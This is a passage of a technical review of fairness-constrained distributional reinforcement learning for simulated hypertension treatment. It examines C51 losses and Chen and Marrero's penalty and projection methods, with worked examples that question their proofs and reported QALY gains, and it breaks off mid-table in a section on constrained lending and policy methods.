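In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced the C51 algorithm and tested it on Atari video games. An ordinary deep Q-network takes a state as input and outputs one number for each action, the estimated expected return. C51's network instead outputs 51 probabilities for each action, one for each of 51 evenly spaced returns. For ten undiscounted years of treatment, these returns could run from 0 to 10 QALYs in steps of 0.2. The algorithm averages the returns for each treatment, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the treatment with the highest average, except for some random choices during training to try other treatments.

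Because the network isn't given the true distributions, it learns from a target that combines one simulated year with its own estimate for the state that follows. Suppose a patient on three drugs stays healthy this year, and the reward is 0.994. The network estimates that the best treatment next year gives an 80% chance of 8 more QALYs and a 20% chance of 3. Adding the reward to each outcome gives a target with an 80% chance of 8.994 and a 20% chance of 3.994.

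Neither number is on the grid, so C51 divides each probability between the two nearest grid values. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this preserves the mean only if the returns stay within the grid's range, since C51 moves any return above the top grid value down to that value.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the target probabilities m and the predicted probabilities p:

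$$L_1 = -\sum_d m_d \log p_d .$$

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower this number, while C51 holds the target fixed. Bellemare and colleagues compute the target with a separate copy of the network, whose weights don't change during these steps, and *Plasticine* (2025) describes the algorithm the same way. If the target weren't fixed, training could lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction instead of moving the prediction towards the target.

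### One training step with two extra patients

Chen and Marrero add the composite patients who represent the healthiest and sickest clusters. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program picks a cluster at random and a patient from it, and simulates one year of treatment for that patient.
2. It simulates the same year for both composites, starting them in the real patient's state and giving them the same treatment.
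3. It builds a C51 target for each of the three.
4. It computes the loss, adjusts the network, and moves on to the real patient's next year.

The loss is

$$L = L_1 + \lambda L_2, \qquad L_2 = -\sum_d m_d^{\text{healthiest}} \log m_d^{\text{sickest}},$$

where L₁ is the usual C51 loss for the real patient, L₂ is the fairness penalty, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary C51.

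Step 3 of the printed algorithm has a small flaw. If a shifted return lands exactly on a grid value, the formulas for its two shares both give zero, so its probability is lost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which writes the same step out as code, notes that this case must be handled separately. On a grid with steps of 0.2, it would happen very often, because a healthy year without drugs has a reward of exactly 1, or five steps. A program that implemented the algorithm as printed would learn nothing from those years. Chen and Marrero's program may well handle this case, and they don't state which grid they used.

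### What the penalty measures

L₂ is meant to measure how differently the two clusters fare. But both composites start the year in the same state with the same treatment, and the same network makes the estimates for all later years, so their targets can differ only if the simulated year goes differently for them.

Suppose the healthiest composite has a 1% chance of a heart attack, stroke or death this year and the sickest has a 3% chance. Both stay healthy in about 96% of simulated years. In those years, both have the same target if only the health condition changes at random, as in Garcia and colleagues' model.

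One would expect a fairness penalty to be zero in that case. Cross-entropy is not, because it includes the entropy of the healthiest composite's target, which is larger when that target is more spread out. So in most simulated years L₂ penalises uncertainty and nothing else. Some invented targets make the problem clearer:

| Healthiest composite | Sickest composite | Gap in means | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
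| Certain of 2 | Certain of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of 9 or 10 | Even chance of 9 or 10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Certain of 10 | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of 4 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of 4 | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of 4 | 0 | 0.33 |

The penalty is lower when both patients are certain to have a terrible result than when each has an even chance of either of two very good ones. It is also lower in the third row, which has a gap, than in the fourth, which has none. L₁ counters these perverse incentives by tying the network's predictions to the simulated patients, but a larger λ weakens that tie.

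Subtracting the entropy would leave the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the composites' targets agree but has the weaknesses already described.

### Whether the penalty reaches the network

There is a more basic difficulty, which is that L₂ contains only targets. If the program holds targets fixed, as C51 does, then L₂ is a constant as far as the network's weights θ are concerned:

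$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_1 + \lambda \nabla_\theta L_2 = \nabla_\theta L_1 .$$

The penalty would increase the loss without changing what the network learns, so λ = 0.75 would produce the same policy as λ = 0, apart from random variation.

Chen and Marrero's results change a great deal with λ, so their program presumably did something else, which they don't describe. They compute the targets with the same network that makes the predictions, and they don't mention a separate copy or say whether gradients pass through the targets. Perhaps gradients pass through the targets in L₂ but not in L₁. If they passed through the targets in both, the method would not be equivalent to C51 at λ = 0, but Chen and Marrero say it is.

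On that reading, the penalty changes the network's estimates for the year ahead. A patient's prescription changes only if a different treatment now has the highest estimate, so the network can lower the penalty by making its estimates wrong, without treating patients any better. If a patient has a 90% chance of 10 QALYs and a 10% chance of 4, moving probability from 4 to 10 lowers the entropy but makes the network underestimate the risk of an early death.

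Chen and Marrero (2026) apply the penalty to the network's predictions instead of its targets, so it can affect the weights even when the targets are fixed.

### Results for the three clusters

Chen and Marrero tested the 2025 method on the simulated hypertension patients over ten years without discounting. They ran 10,000 episodes, each following one patient, or roughly 3,330 for each of the three clusters. Marrero and Yi used 100,000 episodes for a single patient, but their method kept a separate table for each patient and couldn't apply what it learned from one to another.

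The table gives the average return in QALYs for each cluster. The last column compares each fair policy with the λ = 0 policy by dividing the QALYs that some clusters lost by the QALYs that others gained.

| Policy | Healthiest | Middle | Sickest | Mean of clusters | Average pairwise gap | Lost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 (λ = 0) | 9.74 | 7.93 | 5.11 | 7.59 | 3.09 | – |
| λ = 0.10 | 9.18 | 8.01 | 5.29 | 7.49 | 2.59 | 2.15 |
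| λ = 0.25 | 9.01 | 7.66 | 5.56 | 7.41 | 2.30 | 2.22 |
| λ = 0.50 | 8.40 | 7.54 | 5.84 | 7.26 | 1.71 | 2.37 |
| λ = 0.75 | 8.01 | 7.34 | 6.19 | 7.18 | 1.21 | 2.15 |
| Q-learning | 9.24 | 7.50 | 5.32 | 7.35 | 2.61 | – |
| Clinical guidelines | 5.41 | 4.51 | 3.83 | 4.58 | 1.05 | – |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.75 cuts the average gap by 61% and lowers the mean by 0.41 QALYs, or about 5%. This small drop in the mean combines a gain of 1.08 QALYs for the sickest cluster with losses of 1.73 for the healthiest and 0.59 for the middle one. The other two clusters together lost more than two QALYs for every one that the sickest gained. The mean counts the three clusters equally, but the net effect across the whole population would depend on how many patients each one contains.

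Chen and Marrero describe these results too favourably. They report marked improvements for the middle cluster, but it gained only 0.08 QALYs at λ = 0.10 and did worse than under C51 at every higher weight. They also conclude that their method reduces disparities without considerably affecting the healthiest patients, but even at λ = 0.10 those patients lost 0.56 QALYs, equivalent to almost seven months in full health over a decade.

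The penalty doesn't include the middle cluster's composite, so that cluster's worse results must be a side effect, probably because all patients share one set of network weights. Some of the changes may also be noise, and the paper gives no error bars. With an exact solver and a penalty on the gap itself, each further unit of narrowing would reduce overall performance by at least as much as the one before, but here the step from λ = 0.50 to 0.75 reduced it the least per unit.

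### The guidelines have the smallest gap

Following the clinical guidelines is the best policy in the table when judged only on fairness, with an average gap of 1.05 QALYs. A hospital that allowed a gap of at most 1.1 QALYs would have to reject every learned policy.

Yet every cluster does worse under the guidelines than under any other policy. Under the guidelines, the healthiest patients average 5.41 QALYs, less than the sickest patients average at λ = 0.50. Requiring at least 5 QALYs for each cluster would instead favor the learned policies, since they all meet that minimum and the guidelines miss it for two of the three clusters.

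### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose a hospital wanted the healthiest and sickest clusters to be at most 3 QALYs apart. The gap is 3.45 at λ = 0.25 and 2.56 at λ = 0.50, so a suitable weight probably lies in between, but finding it requires training more networks.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are a poor way to enforce firm requirements because a penalty weight sets only the rate at which one objective is traded for another and leaves the final level to training. The weight "has no meaning on its own". In one of their examples, a network must use no more than half of its parameters, and finding a suitable weight takes seven full training runs. The weight in the 2025 fairness method is even harder to interpret, because λ multiplies a cross-entropy and not a gap in QALYs. A reader can't tell from λ = 0.25 how many QALYs of average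 health the method gives up to narrow the gap by one QALY.

For some problems, no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues prove this with a simple example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is the point where sin x equals the limit. With a fixed penalty on sin x, every weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x lower than it needs to be. In Chen and Marrero's results, the gap shrank steadily as λ rose, so their solutions don't seem to jump between extremes like this, at least at the weights they tried.

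Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability. If a hospital has promised a gap of at most 3 QALYs, raising the limit to 3.5 is a visible change that somebody has to defend. Lowering the weight λ from 0.50 to 0.25 relaxes the requirement more, but can look like routine tuning. They recommend stating the limit and letting the program adjust the weight during training. Chen and Marrero leave this to future work in their 2026 paper.

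### Where the gains and losses could come from

Chen and Marrero describe their method as "redistributing returns", but these patients share no resource that a policy could redistribute. The network can also distinguish healthy patients from sick ones, because its inputs include age, blood pressure and medical history. It is therefore unclear why treating the healthiest patients worse would help the sickest.

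The size of the changes is just as puzzling. The 2025 study uses a modified version of Garcia and colleagues' model. In the original, the best policy saved 3,262 QALYs per 100,000 patients compared with the guidelines, or about 0.03 per patient. In Chen and Marrero's table, C51 gains 3.01 per patient over the guidelines, roughly 90 times as much. The healthiest cluster gains 4.33, although most of its patients have normal blood pressure. Garcia and colleagues found that virtually nobody with normal blood pressure gets drugs under either the guidelines or the best policy.

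A rough calculation suggests that prescriptions can't produce such differences. Under C51, the healthiest cluster averages 9.74 QALYs, only 0.26 below the maximum. A different policy could lower this average by prescribing too many drugs, but even five at standard dose subtract only 0.1 QALYs over ten years. It could also lower the average by withholding drugs that were preventing strokes and heart attacks. In the 2026 version of the model, each standard dose cuts the risk of stroke by 21% and of heart attack by 13%, so five doses would leave about 31% of the original stroke risk. Even if every patient in the cluster were taking five drugs and strokes caused the entire loss of 0.26, stopping treatment would raise the loss to only about 0.85, and the cluster would still average more than 9 QALYs. In the table, it averages 8.01 for λ = 0.75 and 5.41 for the guidelines.

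One possible explanation is that the returns for the learned policies are the network's own estimates, which the penalty can change without changing anyone's treatment. The paper doesn't make clear whether they are estimates or results from simulating the finished policies. This explanation wouldn't account for the guideline row, which involves no network, so the set-up may also differ in some way the paper doesn't describe. Until someone resolves this, the table is better evidence of how the penalty weight affects the reported numbers than of what would happen to patients.

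If the returns are real outcomes, the sickest cluster can only have gained because C51 treated those patients badly at λ = 0. That is possible after 10,000 episodes spread over so many kinds of patient, and the penalty may have happened to push the network towards better prescriptions for them. An exact solution of the model would show whether the sickest patients can reach 6.19 QALYs. If they can, a better-trained network would achieve that without the healthiest patients losing 1.73 QALYs.

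## Pulling each patient's estimate towards the best-off patient

In their 2025 study, Chen and Marrero narrowed the gap between risk groups mostly by making the healthiest patients worse off. They designed their April 2026 boosted method to avoid such losses. It pulls each patient's estimated returns towards those of the best-off patient in the same risk group, called the reference patient.

### From survey records to reference patients

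Chen and Marrero drew their sample from US health survey records of Black and white adults for 2009 to 2016. The sample represents 16.72 million Americans aged 50 to 54. They filled in missing measurements statistically and used regressions to project how each person's blood pressure and cholesterol would change with age. They modelled each person separately, with the same 21 treatment options but individual risks, over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.97.

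The learning algorithm isn't given these risks. It learns from 42 simulated lives per patient, in which the doctor usually prescribes the treatment with the highest expected return and sometimes picks one at random. To simulate this, Chen and Marrero first had to calculate the expected returns from the model. So before training began, they already had an estimate of the best treatment for each patient, which is what the algorithm is supposed to find. They don't report how patients would fare if doctors followed that estimate.

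The method then runs as follows:

1. The program clusters the patients into low-, intermediate- and high-risk groups.
2. It trains a distributional algorithm for every patient without any constraint.
3. In each group, it picks the patient with the highest expected return as the reference patient, and stores that patient's return distribution for each state and treatment.
4. It trains again. In each round, it takes a batch of states and treatments from one group, finds the two patients whose estimated distributions differ most over that batch, and adjusts the network to lower a loss that penalises their difference.
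5. After each adjustment, it compares the new estimates with the reference patient's and corrects any that are too far away. Chen and Marrero call this the projection.

For the most different pair, i and j, the loss in step 4 is

$$L = \sum_{(s,a)}\Big[-\sum_d \big(m_d^i \log p_d^i + m_d^j \log p_d^j\big) + \lambda\, D(Z_i,Z_j)\Big].$$

The inner sum is the usual C51 loss for the two patients, with targets m and predictions p. D is the distance between their predicted distributions. Chen and Marrero call it a Wasserstein distance, but their formula gives the Cramér distance. In the main experiment, λ is 0.1.

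D is symmetric, so the penalty pulls the better estimate down as readily as it pulls the worse one up. On its own, it could close the gap by lowering the better estimate. The upward pull has to come from the stored reference, which later training doesn't change.

Finding the most different pair also takes a lot of computation. A group of 400 patients contains 79,800 pairs, and the program has to compare all of them for every batch.

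### How the correction works

For one state and treatment, let Z_i be the patient's stored estimate from the last time the program visited that combination, Z′_i the network's new estimate, and Z* the reference patient's. If the distance from Z′_i to Z* is less than ε, the program accepts the new estimate. Otherwise, it tries to mix the new estimate with the stored one:

$$\alpha Z_i + (1-\alpha) Z_i', \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

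This formula mixes probabilities. If the stored estimate gives an outcome a 10% chance and the new one gives it 30%, an equal mixture gives it 20%. The program looks for a mixture that is within ε of the reference and as close as possible to the new estimate.

The cumulative distribution function of a mixture is the same mixture of the two cumulative functions. At grid point d, the mixture therefore differs from the reference by αa_d + b_d, where a_d = F_i − F′_i and b_d = F′_i − F*. With a grid spacing of Δz, the tolerance requires

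$$\Delta z \sum_d (\alpha a_d + b_d)^2 = \Delta z\,\big(A\alpha^2 + 2B\alpha + C\big) \le \varepsilon^2,$$

where A is the sum of the a_d², B the sum of the products a_d b_d, and C the sum of the b_d². The distance between the mixture and the new estimate is α√(AΔz), which grows in proportion to α. So the program only needs the smallest α that meets the tolerance:

$$\alpha = \frac{-B-\sqrt{B^2 - A\,(C-\varepsilon^2/\Delta z)}}{A}.$$

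Chen and Marrero prove that the correction is a convex quadratic problem and suggest solving it with the commercial software Gurobi. But the problem has only one unknown, so the quadratic formula is enough.

Take a grid with three possible returns, 18, 19 and 20 QALYs, and a tolerance of 0.25. The reference patient is certain of 20.

| | Chance of 18 | Chance of 19 | Chance of 20 | Expected return | Distance from reference |
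|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Stored estimate | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 19.90 | 0.10 |
| New estimate | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 19.40 | 0.42 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 19.65 | 0.25 |

The chances of getting at most 18 and at most 19 are 0 and 0.1 for the stored estimate, and 0.3 and 0.3 for the new one. This gives a = (−0.3, −0.2) and b = (0.3, 0.3), so A = 0.13, B = −0.15 and C = 0.18. The condition becomes

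$$0.13\alpha^2 - 0.30\alpha + 0.18 \le 0.0625,$$

and the smallest α that satisfies it is 0.5. The corrected estimate is halfway between the stored and new ones, and exactly at the tolerance. The network had estimated 19.40 QALYs for this patient, and the program records 19.65.

Sometimes no mixture is close enough. The program then mixes the stored estimate with the reference itself:

$$\rho Z_i + (1-\rho) Z^*.$$

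In the main experiment ρ is 0.9, so each fallback step moves the stored estimate a tenth of the way to the reference. Suppose that in the example the stored estimate had been a 40% chance of 18 and a 60% chance of 20, an expected return of 19.20. Every mixture of this with the new estimate is outside the tolerance, so the fallback applies and gives a 36% chance of 18, for an expected return of 19.28. The network's new estimate, 19.40, was closer to the reference, but the fallback formula doesn't use it, so the program discards whatever the network has just learned about the patient.

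Two details of the method are unclear. Chen and Marrero list α = 0.05 among the settings of their main experiment and test 0.02 and 0.10 as alternatives, although the algorithm is supposed to solve for α each time. In the example, a fixed α of 0.05 would leave the estimate at a distance of 0.41, far outside the tolerance. The printed algorithm also has no step that changes the network's weights to match a corrected estimate. Unless the program saves the corrections and uses them later, the network will keep producing uncorrected estimates.

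### What the proofs guarantee

Chen and Marrero prove that a fallback step always brings the stored estimate closer to the reference. The new Wasserstein distance is at most √ρ times the old one. The Cramér distance in their formula becomes exactly ρ times the old one, because the step multiplies the difference between the cumulative functions by ρ at every grid point. Early in training, the two most different high-risk patients were about 0.6 apart. At ρ = 0.9, an estimate that starts at a Cramér distance of 0.6 from the reference takes 39 fallback steps to get within 0.010 of it.

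This result holds by construction, because mixing any estimate with the reference makes it more like the reference, whatever happens to the patient. Suppose that a patient is certain to get 17 QALYs, whatever the treatment, and the reference patient is certain to get 20. Each time, the network correctly estimates 17 and the program rejects the estimate. After 49 fallback steps, the stored estimate is within the tolerance of 0.010 and has an expected return of 19.98, but the patient still gets 17. Later data can't correct the error, because the program will either reject any new estimate near 17 or give it almost no weight when mixing it with the stored one.

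Their next result, Proposition 1, states that every patient's estimate will eventually come within ε of the reference. One step of the proof is wrong. It applies the mixing result to the network's own output and concludes that

$$W_2(Z_i', Z^*) \le \sqrt{\rho}\; W_2(Z_i, Z^*).$$

The network's output is not a mixture with the reference, so it can be any distance from it. Suppose the stored estimate is 18, the reference is 20 and the new output is 17, each with certainty. The distance to the reference then grows from 2 to 3, although under the inequality it should be at most 1.90. The proof also relies on the program picking the mixture nearest to the reference, but the program picks the acceptable mixture nearest to the network's output.

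The proposition is still true, because it has a simpler proof. Whenever the stored estimate is outside the tolerance, the program either replaces it with one inside or shrinks its distance from the target by a fixed factor, so after enough visits the estimate must be inside. Once it is inside, no correction can move it back out. But this proof uses nothing about the patient or the data, so it would hold even if the network's output were random noise.

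Chen and Marrero draw a much stronger conclusion. They describe Proposition 1 as a guarantee that an update to a treatment policy will never make the distribution of outcomes worse than under the current policy, and compare it to the medical principle of doing no harm. The proof doesn't support this, since it concerns only the distance between estimates. A correction can make a patient worse off by changing which treatment looks best. The returns in this example are invented, and larger than one year's drugs would produce:

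| | No drugs | Three drugs | Treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patient's estimates | 19.80 | 19.70 | No drugs |
| Another patient's true returns | 17.00 | 17.50 | Three drugs |
| That patient's estimates after 18 fallback steps | 19.38 | 19.37 | No drugs |

The network starts with correct estimates and prescribes three drugs. After 18 corrections, it prescribes none. The patient's estimated return has risen from 17.50 to 19.38, while the true return has fallen from 17.50 to 17.00. This danger may be greatest for the worst-off patients, whom the method is supposed to help most, because they are more likely to need several drugs. The best-off patient in a group is probably one of the healthiest and may need few.

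The correction can also lower an estimate. The program chooses the reference patient by overall expected return, but another patient may do better in some circumstances, such as after a stroke. If that patient's estimate for life after a stroke exceeds the reference patient's by more than ε, the program lowers it. Correcting only the estimates below the reference would avoid this.

### Reported outcomes

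The gap between best-off and worst-off patients fell by 80% to 85% in every group. Returns are in discounted QALYs.

| Risk group | Training | Best-off | Median | Worst-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No constraint | 32.35 | 31.62 | 29.75 | 2.60 |
| Low | Boosted | 32.35 | 32.19 | 31.82 | 0.53 |
| Intermediate | No constraint | 26.63 | 26.08 | 24.46 | 2.17 |
| Intermediate | Boosted | 26.63 | 26.35 | 26.26 | 0.37 |
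| High | No constraint | 19.78 | 18.64 | 17.06 | 2.72 |
| High | Boosted | 19.78 | 19.63 | 19.37 | 0.41 |

On these numbers, no patient loses and most gain, so this is the opposite of levelling down. The remaining gaps exceed the tolerance of 0.010, perhaps partly because the program corrects only the states and treatments that come up in its batches, and each may need to come up dozens of times.

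Chen and Marrero conclude that the method helps other patients without worsening outcomes for the best-off. The results for the best-off follow at least partly from the design. In the final policy, each reference patient keeps the treatments that looked best in the unconstrained training, so the constraint does not change those treatments.

They also compared the prescriptions for the best-off and worst-off patients before and after boosting. Treatment became milder in the low-risk group, moderate in the intermediate group and slightly more aggressive in the high-risk group, so the method seems to have changed treatment as well as estimates.

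### Sensitivity to the settings

If the tolerance works as a limit, tightening it should narrow the gaps. In Chen and Marrero's experiments, halving it widened them in all three groups:

| Setting | Low-risk gap | Intermediate gap | High-risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.60 | 2.17 | 2.72 |
| ε = 0.005 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ε = 0.010 (main experiment) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| ε = 0.050 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

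Every patient in the comparison, including the best-off, also does worse at both alternative tolerances. The same happens when ρ changes from 0.90 to 0.80 or 0.95, and when α changes from 0.05 to 0.02 or 0.10. Across these six alternative settings, all 54 reported returns (nine per setting) are lower than in the main experiment.

Chen and Marrero probably chose the three settings for their main experiment because they gave the best results. It would be surprising if they had started with the best value of all three. Choosing settings this way is normal practice, but it makes the main experiment the best of at least seven, so some of its lead over the others is probably luck. They report no error bars for these returns, so a reader can't tell how much of the lead is luck.

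The six alternatives may therefore give a better idea of what to expect, and their results are less favourable. They show a trade-off, though perhaps a good one. Compared with no constraint, worst-off patients still gain 0.6 to 1.8 QALYs, but best-off patients lose 0.2 to 0.9 QALYs, and the median patient does worse in 10 of 18 cases.

These results also cast doubt on the unchanged returns of the best-off patients. The reference patients come from training without a constraint, so their returns shouldn't depend on ε, ρ or α. If the program trained the references once and kept them, every setting should give a best-off return of at least 32.35 in the low-risk group, but all six give less. If it retrained them each time, their returns vary by several tenths of a QALY between runs, so it's a remarkable coincidence that the main experiment matches the unconstrained one to two decimal places in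 all three groups. Perhaps Chen and Marrero copied the best-off figures from the unconstrained run, reasoning that the policy for those patients was the same.

A larger discrepancy is the shortfall in the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon runs at λ = 0, which affects the median and worst-off patients as well as the best-off:

| Low-risk group, λ = 0 | Best-off | Median | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
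| Unconstrained baseline | 32.35 | 31.62 | 29.75 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 28.69 | 26.97 | 26.37 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 29.04 | 27.05 | 26.02 |

The values in the last two rows are more than three QALYs below the baseline throughout, a shortfall larger than the boosted method's gain for the worst-off. The correction step may still have been active in these runs. Chen and Marrero also say the divergences required heavy gradient clipping, which limits how much the network can change in one step. If they left the clipping on at λ = 0, the networks may have learned too slowly.

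### How much a prescription can change

The worst-off patients in Chen and Marrero's three groups gained 2.07, 1.80 and 2.31 QALYs, which is a lot for blood-pressure drugs. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of different systolic blood pressure targets* modelled a lower target for people who had already had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Compared with the standard target of 140, more intensive treatment added an average of 0.08 QALYs per patient over 30 years. Chen and Marrero's worst-off patients gained more than 20 times as much, but the comparison isn't exact, because both sets of patients in the cost-effectiveness model received treatment and an average can hide much larger gains for a few people.

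Boosting made treatment milder in the low-risk group. In this model, drugs never raise the risk of illness, so taking fewer drugs helps only by reducing the drug burden. The model subtracts 0.01 QALYs a year for five drugs at standard dose, which adds up to at most 0.33 over an unlimited discounted lifetime. Milder treatment therefore can't have given the worst-off patient 2.07 more QALYs.

Stronger treatment probably couldn't have produced the reported return of 31.82 either. Without the constraint, this patient was 3.58 QALYs short of the maximum of 33.33. Suppose the patient had been taking no drugs and heart attacks and strokes caused the whole shortfall. Five drugs at standard dose would leave about half the risk of a heart attack and 31% of the risk of a stroke. With the model's mix of 70% heart attacks and 30% strokes, that would cut the shortfall to roughly 1.6 QALYs, but the drug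 burden would add 0.3 to it. The return would be about 31.4, which is below the reported figure.

The gains in the other groups are not ruled out for the same reason. The worst-off high-risk patient started 16.27 QALYs short of the maximum and recovered 14% of that shortfall, and the worst-off intermediate-risk patient recovered 20% of theirs. Better prescriptions could produce these gains if the unconstrained policy had left those patients badly undertreated and much of their shortfall came from heart attacks and strokes.

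The absolute returns are also too high for real people. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) estimates that Americans aged 50 have 32.0 years left to live on average. Among the groups in Chen and Marrero's sample, the average ranges from 27.3 years for Black men to 33.4 for white women. At γ = 0.97, 33.4 years in perfect health are worth 21.3 QALYs. A 50-year-old would have to live in perfect health until the age of 166 to reach the 32.35 reported for the best-off low-risk patient, and until 123 to match even the worst-off low-risk patient without the constraint.

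One possible explanation is that the simulated patients don't grow older. According to the survival figures from Arias and colleagues, about 0.46% of Americans in their early fifties die each year. If that risk stayed the same for life, the expected return in perfect health would be

$$\frac{1}{1-0.97 \times (1-0.0046)} \approx 29 \text{ QALYs},$$

which is between the reported returns for the low- and intermediate-risk groups. Chen and Marrero include age in the patient's state so that risks can rise over time. But they also explain that their projections let them reduce the state to ten health conditions, with transition probabilities that don't change. If the program dropped age in the process, patients would keep the death risk of a 50-year-old forever. Any real benefit of treatment would then go on for much longer than it could in life, and both the gaps and the gains would be too large.

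### Better treatment or better-looking estimates

Sharing information between similar patients could produce real improvements. With 42 simulated lives of about 30 years each and a yearly risk of 0.5%, a patient's data contain only about six heart attacks or strokes, far too few to tell which dose suits that patient best. Statisticians often improve such noisy estimates by pulling them towards the average of a group.

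Chen and Marrero's method pulls each patient's estimate towards the highest estimate in the group, which is likely to be too high. Suppose that 400 patients can all expect exactly 20 QALYs, and that single lives vary around this with a standard deviation of 3. If the program estimates each patient's return by averaging 42 lives, each estimate has a standard error of 0.46. By chance alone, the highest of the 400 estimates will typically be about 21.4 and the lowest about 18.6.

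The unconstrained results would show a gap of about 2.7 QALYs between identical patients. After correction, every patient's estimate would be near 21.4, and the worst-off patient would seem to have gained 2.7 QALYs without any change in health. A neural network smooths out some of this noise because patients share its weights, but comparing the extremes of a large group will still exaggerate the differences.

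Because these patients don't compete for drugs, real gains are only possible if the baseline is undertrained. The comparison with other algorithms suggests that undertraining is a serious problem in these experiments. Q-learning and a deep Q-network are designed to maximise the same expected return as the distributional algorithm for the same simulated patients, but for the best-off low-risk patient they reached only 27.44 and 31.15 QALYs, compared with its 32.35. If the returns are accurate, at least two of the three algorithms fell short of the best policy by more than a QALY. The unconstrained distributional algorithm may also have fallen short for some patients, and the constraint may have corrected some of those mistakes.

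The reported returns may also be the corrected estimates rather than what patients would experience. Chen and Marrero label their plots of the return distributions as learned, and the low-risk gain is hard to explain otherwise. However, their appendix describes evaluating the policy on 55,000 simulated lives and defines the reported value as the average over those lives. If the table comes from that evaluation, the returns are outcomes in the simulation.

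Even then, the results for individual patients could be noisy. In Garcia and colleagues' survey data, each record represents about 14,500 people, which suggests that Chen and Marrero's sample has around 1,150 records. If they spread 55,000 lives evenly over those patients, each patient's result would be based on only about 48 lives.

For the low-risk group, edited estimates or a fault in the simulation seem more likely explanations than better treatment. For the other two groups, the changed prescriptions could have led to some real improvement, but the published numbers don't show how much.

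Chen and Marrero acknowledge that errors in the estimates matter most when there are few simulated lives to learn from. They say their theory provides a bound connecting the learned constraints to true outcomes, but their proofs in the appendix cover only estimates. They also warn that any mistake in the risk equations, the assumed drug effects or the projections will carry over to the policy. They regard testing on observational data as a critical next step, and suggest adding explicit safety thresholds and limits on the burden of treatment in future versions.

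Checking whether the simulated patients really do better doesn't require observational data. If the state has only ten health conditions, a computer can calculate a patient's exact expected return under any finished policy by solving ten linear equations. Doing this for the constrained and unconstrained policies would show which patients gained or lost.

Researchers can also check estimates by simulation, as *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) does for other distributional algorithms. For each trained program, the paper selects 49 states and the two leading actions in each. For each action, it runs the simulation 2,000 times from that state, with the first action fixed and the program choosing all later actions, and compares the results with the learned distribution. It also compares two halves of the same runs to show how large a difference chance alone can produce. Assuming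 a standard deviation of 3 QALYs, simulating 2,000 lives per patient instead of 42 would reduce the standard error from 0.46 to 0.07, small enough to confirm or rule out a gain of two QALYs.

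## Constraining the policy itself while it learns

Chen and Marrero's tolerance limits how much the network's estimates can differ, but patients' actual outcomes can still differ by much more. Other researchers apply the limit to the policy itself, so that their programs use a policy only if the gap between the groups' returns under it would be at most ε. Their experiments involve loan applicants, simulated robots and film ratings rather than patients.

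### When every group responds alike

Wen and colleagues simulated a bank that makes repeated lending decisions about the same people. A refusal can make an applicant less able to repay later loans, for example by driving them to more expensive lenders, so each decision affects who looks creditworthy later. The bank's approval rates for white applicants and for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants could differ by at most 10 percentage points.

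Their program draws many candidate policies at random and simulates each one. It favours the candidates with the smallest gaps until enough of them meet the limit. It then favours the most profitable of those and draws the next candidates from near them.

| Lending policy | Bank's reward | Gap in loan rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, race-blind | 10.43 | 42 |
| Constraint that ignores later effects of decisions | 10.41 | 14 |
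| Wen and colleagues' method | 10.40 | 10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Meeting the limit reduced the bank's reward by only 0.3%. A constraint that did not account for how lending changes applicants missed the limit by four points, which is a good reason to constrain long-run returns rather than single decisions.

Wen and colleagues also give an exact method, which uses a linear programme and assumes that the groups share the same dynamics. This means that two people in the same state who get the same decision have the same chance of moving to each next state, whatever their group. Patients rarely fit this assumption. In Chen and Marrero's simulation, for example, every patient has their own risk of a heart attack or stroke. The method probably doesn't need such a strong assumption, because its derivation relies only on people staying in the same group.

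If the bank doesn't know the dynamics, Wen and colleagues suggest exploring with a cautious policy for a fixed number of episodes, where an episode is one person's full course of decisions. The bank then estimates the dynamics from the results and switches once to the best policy for those estimates. The cautious policy must give everyone the same expected benefit at every step, whatever their state. A loan lottery does this, but no treatment policy can if the benefit is measured in QALYs.

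### Starting from a fair policy

Satija and colleagues let each group have its own dynamics and update the policy throughout learning. Their method needs a starting policy whose gap, ε₀, is known and smaller than ε. In each episode, the program does the following:

1. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities for each group from the data so far.
2. It calculates a high estimate and a low estimate of each group's return under the starting policy.
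3. It subtracts one group's low estimate from the other's high estimate, in both directions. If either result exceeds (ε + ε₀)/2, the data are still too thin, and the program uses the starting policy again.
4. Otherwise, it finds every policy whose worst-case gap, calculated in the same way, is at most ε.
5. It uses the most promising of these policies for one episode and adds the results to its data.

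The high and low estimates come from adding a margin to each yearly reward or subtracting it:

$$\hat r \pm (1+|Z||S|H)\sqrt{C/N}.$$

|Z| is the number of groups, |S| the number of states and H the number of years. N is how many times this treatment for this group in this state and year appears in the program's data, and C is a number that grows slowly with the length of the experiment. Nine times as much data makes the margin a third as wide.

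Suppose that two groups of equal size can receive standard or intensive treatment, there is only one decision, and ε is 1. The starting policy gives intensive treatment to a random 10% of each group, so the program knows less about it. The numbers are invented returns in QALYs:

| | Standard | Intensive |
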